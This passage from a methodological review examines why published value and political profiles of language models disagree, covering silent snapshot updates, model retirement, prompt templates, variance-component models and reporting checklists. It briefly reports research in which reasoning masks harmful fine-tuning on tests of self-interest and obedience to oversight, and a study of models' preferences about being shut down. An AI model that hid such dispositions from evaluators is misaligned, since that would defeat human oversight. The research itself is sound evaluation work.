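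Kirgis reports this trend for every provider in the list of findings, but for "almost all" in the results section. The study included only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI, which is too few to show a trend. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the data can't separate the effect of recency from that of capability.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They sent 150,000 queries to each model and converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They report that successive releases in one family have divergent profiles, and they call the model version essential information in any study of values. For OpenAI's models, they report the distance from the average human profile and how much each model's own answers vary.

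| | Distance to human average | Spread | Highest-ranked values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 | 0.099 | stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.116 | stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | 0.080 | stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 | stimulation, hedonism, universalism |

These distances put GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 closer to the human average than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas Kirgis found the later OpenAI models further away. The two studies used different questions and different human samples, so both results may be correct, but neither justifies a general claim that newer models are less like people. Zhang and colleagues also say that later generations give more tightly clustered answers, but GPT-5 has the largest spread of the four models in their table.

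The ranking of values is a better guide than the distance is to how much the model family has changed. Stimulation ranks first in all four models, but the values ranked second and third change with almost every release.

Results from political tests are also mixed. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compared 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found the newer models less left-leaning. Kirgis's result suggests the opposite if one reads high care and low loyalty as liberal, but moral judgments differ from political positions, and his study goes only as far as GPT-4.5.

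Some measures rise and fall between versions without any trend. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models respond to pairs of politically opposed prompts. GPT-4 scored 40.8%, GPT-5 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is almost as large as the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the size of a change in version number does not indicate how much the answers changed.

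### Which stage of training moves the answers

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and saved copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. They therefore measured values as stances in free text rather than as questionnaire scores.

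Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the example answers. When Llama 3 3B was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach values.

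Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization with standard datasets causes little or no further change, but one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Most effects were smaller, and Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ more in style than in stance. To test this, they created 9,453 prompts, each with two answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answers as better, another method, DPO, raised support on immigration by 0.53, but a third, PPO, still changed almost nothing.

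A company that replaces its example answers to make a model more helpful could unintentionally change the model's value profile. Outsiders can measure the change but can rarely trace it to a training stage, because companies seldom publish their training data or intermediate copies of the model. Commercial models are also much larger and their training is more elaborate, so the balance between the stages may differ.

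### The March and June 2023 snapshots

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known comparison of snapshots, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. One test consisted of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions, while the June version answered 22.1% and often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both versions, but 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice to see how much of this change was chance. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from the change of version.

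*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this kind of check a null test. Two samples from the same model should differ only by noise, and researchers need to know how large that noise is before they can claim that a model has changed. Without this test, a reader of the 2023 paper could not have told whether 27% was a lot.

Duan and colleagues profiled the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tlaie profiled the June version, so the new snapshot may explain part of the disagreement between their profiles. However, Chen and colleagues report how many opinions changed but not in which direction, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in an average.

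For GPT-4, the main problem is missing answers. A profile of the June version would be based on only the 330 or so questions it answered out of 1,506, which are not a random sample. But refusals also depend on the prompt template, since Nunes and colleagues got usable questionnaires from most of their runs with the same version.

Chen and colleagues also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability. Several details in the paper by Chen and colleagues support this distinction:

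- The June version called nearly every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy when half the numbers are prime. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller gap.
- The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 52% for the March version.

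The objection applies only partly to value profiles. A profile describes how a model answers, so if the model's ratings change, the profile changes, regardless of what the model can still do. But if a model starts refusing to give ratings, researchers learn nothing about the ratings it would have given, although its users see different behaviour.

### When the name hides the version

A provider can point an alias to a different model snapshot between two rounds of a study without the researcher noticing. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and others that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same undated API name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. OpenAI may have pointed the name to a new snapshot or changed the serving layer, and researchers can't tell which from the name alone.

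Value profiles are even harder to reproduce in chat apps, because the company chooses the model, the hidden instructions and the search tools. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's results on language tests and found that they changed abruptly between March and April and again between June and July. These jumps suggest updates, but their timing is only indirect evidence.

Later projects monitored political answers:

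- Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They saw both gradual drift and sudden steps, some of which matched no known update, according to Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.
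- *Changing Tunes* put 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged.
- Brookings' *Is the Politicization of Generative AI Inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to shifts in American politics.

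The last two findings are compatible, because a small average shift over hundreds of weekly questions could easily go unnoticed in a short quiz.

Vasilyev's own study shows which changes an ordinary user can notice. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. He found three changes in the services. The score sizes below are absolute values.

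| | Visible sign | Change in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, six days in September | gave its knowledge cutoff as August instead of January 2026 | comments 16% longer; average reform score 3.41 instead of 3.67 |
| Mistral, from 27 September | renamed and missing menu options | average size of action scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence from 4.05 to 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5, five days in September | none | average size of action scores 2.04 instead of 2.80 at high effort, and 1.97 instead of 2.89 at maximum effort |

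Vasilyev identified the five unusual Opus days by looking at the answers, which makes a difference easy to find. He therefore also compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all days after it. Opus 5 still differed significantly between the two periods on 11 of 12 measures, although he used the same model throughout.

Someone who tested Opus 5 only on 18 September could have published an unusually neutral profile that a repeat test in October would have failed to replicate. Differences between companies were a larger source of disagreement than such episodes. Chatbots from different companies differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, while each configuration's action scores, except Mistral's, differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average after 25 days. Part of the difference over time came from the order of the items, which Vasilyev changed daily.

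### Changes behind a fixed snapshot

If a study uses a dated or otherwise fixed model name, the name won't be redirected to a newer version, but the serving layer can still change. For instance, GPT-4o's rate of answering Yes to the trolley problem fell by half within nine days while the API reported the same snapshot.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) documents a similar case for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose undated name refers to fixed weights. Huang compared the model's answers to moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. With reasoning switched off, its preference based on the order of the options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its tendency to answer differently when "approve" became "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about animals that it had answered before. Huang found no notice from Anthropic of these changes.

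Claude models gave the same answers to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when retested two to four weeks later, which is a good baseline for comparison. The estimate for the order effect is less certain because it rests on 11 groups of matching questions, though two larger comparisons also showed a drop of 41% to 48%.

Both of his measures concern how a model responds to a question's format, so they don't show that Sonnet 4.6's moral position changed. They still matter for questionnaires, because a weaker order effect can change the scores in a study that lists the answer labels in only one order. The two measures also show why an outsider who tracks a single number could miss a change.

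The amount of reasoning also changed. In June, when Huang requested a low level of reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 279 characters before answering. In August it wrote none. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning shifts models' scores on Schwartz's values, raising hedonism and achievement most, so a provider could change a model's value profile by changing when the model reasons.

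Reasoning can also hide a change in the weights. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, even a copy trained on advice that was 75% harmful answered tests of self-interest and obedience to oversight much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. A researcher who compares two versions only with reasoning on may therefore miss a difference between them.

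A sudden change in results can be weak evidence of a silent update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate other AI agents and measured how strongly its preferences influenced them. The average influence was 1.176 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but eight exact zeros could also come from a program that no longer reads the replies correctly. Only the raw outputs could rule this out.

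### Retired models

Researchers can no longer rerun most of the early value profiles because OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 engines, including text-davinci-003, and the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that research on such models no longer applies once they are retired. They treat retirement as part of a wider "versioning problem", in which a result applies only to the system as it ran on the day it was tested. Closed models could in principle support reliable evaluation if providers let researchers choose an exact version, kept it available for a reasonable period and gave trustworthy assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this. Anthropic's promise to leave the weights behind a model name unchanged meets the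 first condition, but Huang's results show that behaviour can still change.

Some conclusions still hold after a model is retired. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that something can happen. Park and colleagues' reversal of text-davinci-003's stated politics is one such proof. The claim that a model has a particular authority score is different, because its usefulness depends on whether others can get the same score.

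Stored answers can partly replace a retired model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could compare Grok 3 from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 from July only because its author had saved the older model's answers in the same conversations. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends daily or weekly monitoring because researchers usually can't collect answers from a past model.

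### What open weights solve

Researchers who download a model's weights can keep using the same version, whatever its developer does later. They can also run the model without a company's filters and hidden instructions. Oh and Demberg reproduced an earlier result for Llama-2-7B-chat almost exactly this way. These advantages disappear if researchers use the model through a hosting company, as Nunes and colleagues did with Llama 2, because the company then controls the serving layer.

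Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but they list several reasons why results may still not be reproducible. A developer can replace or delete the files, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if possible. Hardware and software versions can also affect the model's answers.

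Another cause is quantization, the kind of compression that Tlaie's laptop probably required. With four bits per weight instead of the usual 16, each stored number can have only 16 different values. Two researchers who both report using "Llama 2 70B" may therefore have run models with different weights.

The chat template, the code that adds markers to a prompt to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, can also differ. Chat models learn from conversations with these markers, so if a researcher leaves the template out, the model may continue the questionnaire like a base model instead of answering it. Some templates add a default system prompt or the current date, so two people can type the same question and send the model different text.

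## How much of the disagreement each source explains

Templates, sampling settings and model changes can each shift a value profile, but the published papers can't show how much each contributed to their disagreements, because two papers usually differ in several of these at once. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) describes the same problem in research on AI systems' preferences. Four studies reached conflicting conclusions using different questions, models and prompt formats at different times, and no team had tried its questions in another team's format.

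Even two papers on the same model give little information about how much scores vary between testing procedures. The authority scores that Park and colleagues and Duan and colleagues report for text-davinci-003 differ by about 1.85 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If their procedures were two random draws from all the ways of testing the model, the estimated standard deviation between procedures would be 1.85/√2 ≈ 1.3 points. But with only two draws, and assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to more than 40 points.

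### A model of the score

To separate the sources, one can write a foundation score as a sum:

Yₛₜᵣ = μ + aₛ + bₜ + (ab)ₛₜ + eₛₜᵣ.

Here Yₛₜᵣ is the score from run r of snapshot s with template t, and μ is the grand mean over all snapshots, templates and runs. The term aₛ is how far snapshot s tends to score above or below μ, and bₜ is the same for template t. The interaction (ab)ₛₜ covers cases where a template affects snapshots differently, for example if reversing the labels raises the care score in one snapshot and leaves it unchanged in another. The term eₛₜᵣ is the chance variation of a single run, including any interaction of the run with the snapshot and template.

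The variance of each term is a variance component. If the terms are independent, the components add up to the total variance, and each source's share is its component divided by that total.

For a single snapshot tested with T templates and R runs of each, the variance of the mean score is

σ_T²/T + σ_R²/(TR),

where σ_T² is the variance between templates and σ_R² the variance between runs. With only one snapshot, σ_T² includes the interaction. More runs shrink the second part of the formula but not the first.

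The table uses invented values: a standard deviation of 0.5 points between templates and 0.3 between runs.

| Templates | Runs per template | Total runs | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.11 |

With one template, increasing the number of runs from 50 to 1,000 barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 50 runs over five templates cuts it by more than half. Results from two papers that each use one template and 50 runs would typically differ by √2 × 0.50 ≈ 0.7 points, even with no change in the model. The error calculated from each paper's runs alone would be 0.3/√50 ≈ 0.04, about a twelfth of the true error.

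The invented values are not extreme. The template value is about as large as the shift caused by reversing the answer scale in a small Gemma model. However, the run value is more than twice the estimate for one run of DeepSeek V3 at a low temperature.

Using the same template for two snapshots removes much of the problem, because bₜ is part of both scores and cancels in their difference. Only the interaction and the run noise can then distort the comparison.

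Reporting only the error between runs is an example of the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test particular words and generalize as if the choice of words made no difference. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 items. It was right 61.2% of the time with one wording and 88.6% with another. Each figure came from 500 trials, for which the usual margin of error is at most about four percentage points. Ball and colleagues conclude that a margin based on sampling alone is a lower bound.

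### Published estimates

No study seems to have estimated the snapshot, template and run components together for the MFQ-30 or the PVQ. The closest work uses other questionnaires or tasks and compares different models instead of snapshots of one model.

Hung used generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in measurements among its sources. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Each model answered in five prompt formats, five times per format. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted which it would choose. Two formats measured how bad an outcome had to become before the model gave up points to avoid it, and in the last the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes. Three models returned too few scorable answers, so the shares below come from the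 other five.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome: all models and formats rate some outcomes higher | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome: a model's own priorities, whatever the format | 2.7% |
| Format × outcome: a format favours some outcomes in all models | 29.7% |
| Model × format × outcome: a model's priorities change with the format | 18.6% |
| Differences between runs | 31.1% |

Hung standardized the scores within each model and format, which removed differences in overall level, much as centring does for the PVQ. Of the variance that distinguishes one model's priorities from another's (the second and fourth rows), 87.6% depends on the format. Estimation noise alone can't explain this, since simulated data without any format effect gave 27.8% on average and at most 44.2%.

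Run noise is the largest source of disagreement for a single measurement, but averaging over runs reduces it quickly. Hung calculated a coefficient from 0 to 1 for how well a model's profile would reproduce with new formats and new runs. It was 0.05 for one format and one run, and 0.35 for five formats with five runs each. Doubling the runs per format would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52.

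These figures probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary template change, because the formats are different tasks. Switching between them is more like switching from rating MFQ-30 items to choosing the more moral of two statements, as in MoralBench. The formats are also not independent draws. Averaged over the models, the choice format and the prediction of that choice correlate at 0.99. Hung also sent all requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to various hosting companies. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, found that even open weights and temperature 0 don't guarantee reproducible results through such a service. Three of the five models behind Hung's shares are open-weight, so part of the "run" component may come from differences between hosts.

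Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran a test closer to a value questionnaire. They gave 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, on subjects such as abortion, trust and national pride. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across ten seeds to the standard deviation across 30 prompts, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning noise was larger than the typical difference between models.

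The threshold is stricter than it looks because it adds standard deviations instead of variances. If both standard deviations are 0.6, their sum is 1.2, but the standard deviation of the combined noise is only 0.85. Each prompt also seems to have been run only once, and at the default temperature for the three commercial models, so the prompt figures for those models include some run noise. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns that few answers per prompt inflate the estimated difference between prompts. In the invented example, single runs with many templates would show a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.58 between templates instead of the true 0.50.

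Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, avoided this problem by reading the probability of every answer directly. They tested 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on two personality questionnaires, with each model playing five personas. They combined five versions each of the instructions, the answer symbols, the item and the persona's description, which made 625 prompts per item and persona. On the Big Five Inventory, switching between two equivalent prompts moved the answers by 0.5 to 1.05 labels on average, depending on the model. For many items, these four features together explained more variation than the choice of persona. The instructions and answer symbols generally mattered more than the paraphrases of the item and the persona's description.

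The share of disagreement that a source explains also depends on what else varies in the study. Five more contrasting personas would have reduced the templates' share without making any model less sensitive to wording. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, show how much the choice of outcome matters. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each, and scored the same replies in two ways.

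| | Model | Prompt | Model × prompt | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of the ideas | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |

Some prompts were meant to increase originality, for instance by giving the model a highly creative persona, so the 36% partly reflects deliberate steering. The figures in either row can't be applied to a moral questionnaire.

### Which templates count

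A more basic objection is that variance between templates is meaningful only for a defined set of possible templates, and no such set exists. Researchers write a few versions that seem reasonable rather than sampling at random, and one unusual version can dominate the result.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates variance components for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With four prompt variants, the components involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth variant lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were incomplete. Keeping this variant and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

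Messing excluded it under a rule that all variants must have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The rule is sensible for estimating a model's accuracy on MMLU, but the published moral foundations studies differ in some of these features, including the answer format. A template variance estimated under this rule could therefore be small and still leave most of the studies' disagreement unexplained.

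The usual reply from generalizability theory is that researchers can define a wider set of prompts and treat their own as a sample from it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three kinds of prompt as examples of the strategies in common use, but they were hand-picked and may not represent those strategies. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the variants they chose, and Ball and colleagues note that deciding which details shouldn't matter is often subjective.

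The objection is much weaker for disagreements between existing papers, because their templates are already known. A researcher could test all the published templates and measure the spread in results without assuming that the templates were randomly sampled. That assumption is needed only to predict how much the next paper will differ.

Some features shouldn't count as random. A rating scale can run in only two directions, so a study can test both and report the difference. Messing similarly treats temperature as a dose that researchers set deliberately.

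### A crossed experiment with open weights

A crossed experiment runs every template on every snapshot the same number of times. Researchers can still do this with Llama 2, using the templates from the papers that tested it. To estimate the effect of a new version, they would need successive releases of the same size, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The experiment needs 12,000 answers: two releases, 20 templates, 10 runs and the 30 scored items of the MFQ-30. The main reason for using 20 templates is to measure the template component. With T templates, the relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(T − 1)), ignoring run noise and assuming a normal distribution. That is 35% with five templates and 16% with 20. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) has a similar crossed design, with three prompts, three temperatures and three runs for each of 12 open models, but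 with three prompts the error is about 50%.

The design would also measure the change between releases far more precisely than two separate papers could. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which is also an invented value, and the standard deviation between runs is again 0.3. The standard error of the difference between the releases, averaged over these templates, is √(2 × 0.04/20 + 2 × 0.09/200) = 0.07 points. Two papers with one template each would typically differ by ten times that, or 0.7 points, even if the releases were identical.

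*CAPE* (2025), a method for testing models' personality, changes temperature, option wording, option order, instructions and item wording one at a time. This needs fewer runs but can't show whether, say, reversing the options matters only with certain instructions. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, sampled 300 combinations of eight features for each model they gave the Political Compass Test. They separated the variance of a political score C into two parts:

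Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]),

where s is a prompt. The first part is the average uncertainty of the answers under a fixed prompt, which corresponds to the run component. The second is the variation of the expected score between prompts. Because Debevc and colleagues calculated both from the probabilities of the answer options, they did not need repeated runs.

Several details could spoil the experiment:

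- The researchers should run the model on their own hardware, since a routing service could add differences between hosts.
- If they sample answers, each item needs its own seed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that one seed for a whole test pushed a Qwen model's answers towards the same letters. The share of each letter then varied between runs almost 12 times as much as chance would predict. In a questionnaire, such errors could add up across a foundation's six items instead of cancelling.
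- Unscorable answers have to stay in the data as a separate result. The three models that Hung dropped included Claude, which refused 18.4% of the questions, so leaving out such models changes which population the components describe.
- The analysis should cover single items as well as foundation scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* points out that an average for each template can hide large changes in individual answers.

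### What nobody can recover for a retired model

For a retired API model, the missing combinations of snapshot and template can never be filled in. For each foundation, the difference between Duan and colleagues' score for the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tlaie's score for the June snapshot is

(a_March − a_June) + (b_Duan − b_Tlaie) + interaction + run noise.

Recovering Tlaie's scores from the stored outputs and estimating the run noise from repeated answers would still leave one equation with three unknown terms. Giving both templates to a model that is still available would show how much the results differ for that model, but the gap might have been larger or smaller in GPT-3.5 Turbo because of the interaction between template and model.

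Providers can withdraw models before researchers have checked their results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently eight models identified the structure of prompts, and the provider withdrew four of the models within ten weeks. Another model, a version of DeepSeek, had returned no usable result. Sarkar suspects that the time limit in his program was too short, but he can't test this because that model is no longer available either.

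API models also need a variance component for the date, since all runs from one day share the same state of the serving layer. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem, for example, shifted within nine days. If the date has a variance of σ_D² and the researcher spreads the runs evenly over D days, the date adds σ_D²/D to the variance of the mean. Researchers can estimate this component by repeating the same templates on several days while the model is still online. If all the runs come from a single day, no later analysis can separate the date's effect from the scores.

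## What a study should report so that others can compare its profile

Much of the information that could explain why two profiles differ is available only while a researcher is collecting answers. This includes the day each reply arrived, the backend that produced it and the number of replies the program discarded. Several groups have therefore proposed what authors should record.

### Lessons from a replication and a self-audit

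Himmelreich draws six lessons from his repetition of the trolley experiment, in which GPT-4o's answers shifted within nine days:

1. Preregister the method, meaning publish the plan before collecting answers. Otherwise researchers can try several prompts and report the one whose result they like.
2. Use several prompts.
3. Collect answers on several dates, even from a fixed snapshot.
4. Save the API's backend identifier, system_fingerprint, with every response.
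5. Analyse refusals and evasive replies instead of excluding them.
6. Distinguish safety behaviour from moral judgment.

Himmelreich did not preregister his own study or save the fingerprint. The advice on safety behaviour is the most debatable, because a refusal can itself be a moral position. Himmelreich replies that GPT-4o's refusal rate for an identical prompt changed between dates, which is a good reason not to treat a refusal as the model's settled view. A researcher can avoid the dispute by reporting refusals separately, without interpreting them.

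Sarkar audited the ranking in his study of prompt structure, which orders eight models by consistency. Of the seven claims and assumptions he re-examined, only the claim that the last-place model was the least consistent remained strongly supported. That model stayed last in 99% of resampled versions of the data, while the first-place model stayed first in only 68%. Other results depended on choices he had not written down. When he had measured the same model and prompt more than once, he had to choose which measurement to count, and another reasonable rule changed the figures for four of the eight models. His documentation also described a tolerance as relative when it was absolute in the code. Depending on which reading was used, either 80 or 50 of the 98 results had stabilized early.

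The provider has since withdrawn 10 of the 15 models the study names. Sarkar could still find the errors because he had saved 293 raw outputs. He writes that half the paper would be unfalsifiable with only summary tables.

Sarkar picked the claims himself and the task has nothing to do with values, so one in seven is not a failure rate for the field. The causes he found are more informative than the count, because value profiles depend on similar choices. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, describe both a majority vote and an average. Sarkar's check on rankings would also work for nearest-group labels. A researcher can resample the items and runs, recalculate the label each time and report how often it stays the same.

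### Checklists for language model research

Medical researchers were early to issue a detailed checklist. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every kind of study, and much of the rest concerns patients and clinical use. REFORMS, by Kapoor and others, covers science based on machine learning in general and has no items on prompts or temperature. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a reporting guideline for health economics, has eight modules, including data quality and the uncertainty of results.

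*GUIDE-LLM*, a form for behavioural and social science, fits value questionnaires better. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) describes its development. The paper's 81 authors include Atari, who was first author on the paper that introduced the MFQ-2. A core team drafted 29 items, 68 experts rated them, and 80 experts then voted on a revised list of 22. Fourteen items received the required majority of more than two thirds.

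All 80 experts voted to include the exact model version and access date, and 79 voted to include the exact prompts. Conversation transcripts got 53 votes (66.2%), one fewer than needed. The risk that test material was in the training data got 56.2%, and comparison with other models or methods got 48.8%. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept the rejected items as optional. Several experts had told them informally that such items were valuable but not relevant to every study.

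Transcripts may matter more for value profiles than some of the compulsory items, because once a model is retired, only its saved answers remain. A compulsory item on sharing code also mentions logs and transcripts, but an author who shares only the code can still tick "Yes".

Under the stricter checklist by Michaelov and colleagues, authors who make general claims about a model must state whether it is clearly identified, stable and available to others. For a model available only through an API, the answer is generally "No" unless the provider guarantees that the complete system, including its filters, stays the same. Authors who answer "No" must justify their choice of model. Most published profiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would need this justification.

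Earlier, in 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling recommended open-weight models for labelling texts because of what they found when they repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. As Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) recount in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, results varied more between runs for the language models than for crowd workers, except for a Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several models against a single pool of workers, which may make the workers look more consistent than they are.

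They propose judging a rerun by whether its result falls within a range fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean. This is sensible for sampled answers, but a study of a value profile would have to report which sources of variation the range covers. An average of ten runs of DeepSeek V3 has a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 points, so the range would extend about 0.08 points either side of the mean. A replication with a different template could easily fall outside it even if the model had not changed. The criterion also favours noisy studies, because their ranges are wider and easier to fall within.

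### Whether authors comply

The best evidence on reporting comes from medicine. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology papers published between the end of November 2022 and December 2024. The table gives the percentage of papers that reported each detail before and after TRIPOD-LLM was published on 25 July 2024.

| | Before | After |
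|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6 | 28.7 |
| Access date | 37.1 | 34.4 |
| Full prompts | 51.6 | 30.3 |
| Number of attempts | 27.4 | 18.0 |
| Temperature or similar settings | 13.7 | 19.4 |

Only the decline in reporting of prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is a weak test of the checklist, because the later period lasted just five months and researchers had probably written many of those papers before the checklist came out. The comparison does show how rarely authors report such details without being asked. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, also found that prompting details were often missing and code was seldom shared.

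*GUIDE-LLM* is too new for a similar count. At least two studies include the form: *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which studies the models themselves.

A compulsory checklist does not guarantee good answers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers without its checklist, but according to the instructions reprinted in *PrivacySIM* (2026), it generally does not reject them for answering "No". Feuerriegel and colleagues concede that authors can reduce any checklist to box-ticking, but argue that a short reminder is worth having because papers often omit even exact model versions and prompts.

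### A minimum record for a value profile

The record below draws on these proposals and on the causes of disagreement between published profiles. The last column shows whether *GUIDE-LLM*'s compulsory items already cover each entry.

| Entry | What to record | Reason | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | snapshot, size, base or chat, compression, provider or download source | one product name can refer to several models | yes |
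| Dates | the day of every run | behaviour can change behind a fixed name | partly |
| Backend | an identifier for each response, or repeated control prompts | model names do not reveal serving-layer changes | no |
| Template | full text, system prompt, order of labels and items, one conversation or many | reversing the labels can shift a score by half a point | yes |
| Items and scoring | questionnaire version, 0–5 or 1–6 coding, rule for combining answers | a coding mix-up shifts every score by one point | partly |
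| Settings | temperature, seed, reasoning level and amount | the mean answer and the most probable answer can differ | mostly |
| Runs | number per item, template and date | readers need it to calculate the sampling error | mostly |
| Valid-answer rate | share for each item, and the treatment of other replies | counting a refusal as 0 lowers a score | partly |
| Raw answers | every reply with its item, template, run and time | others can recalculate scores after the model's retirement | partly |
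| Spread across templates | all scale scores for each template | repeated runs of one template can't reveal its bias | no |
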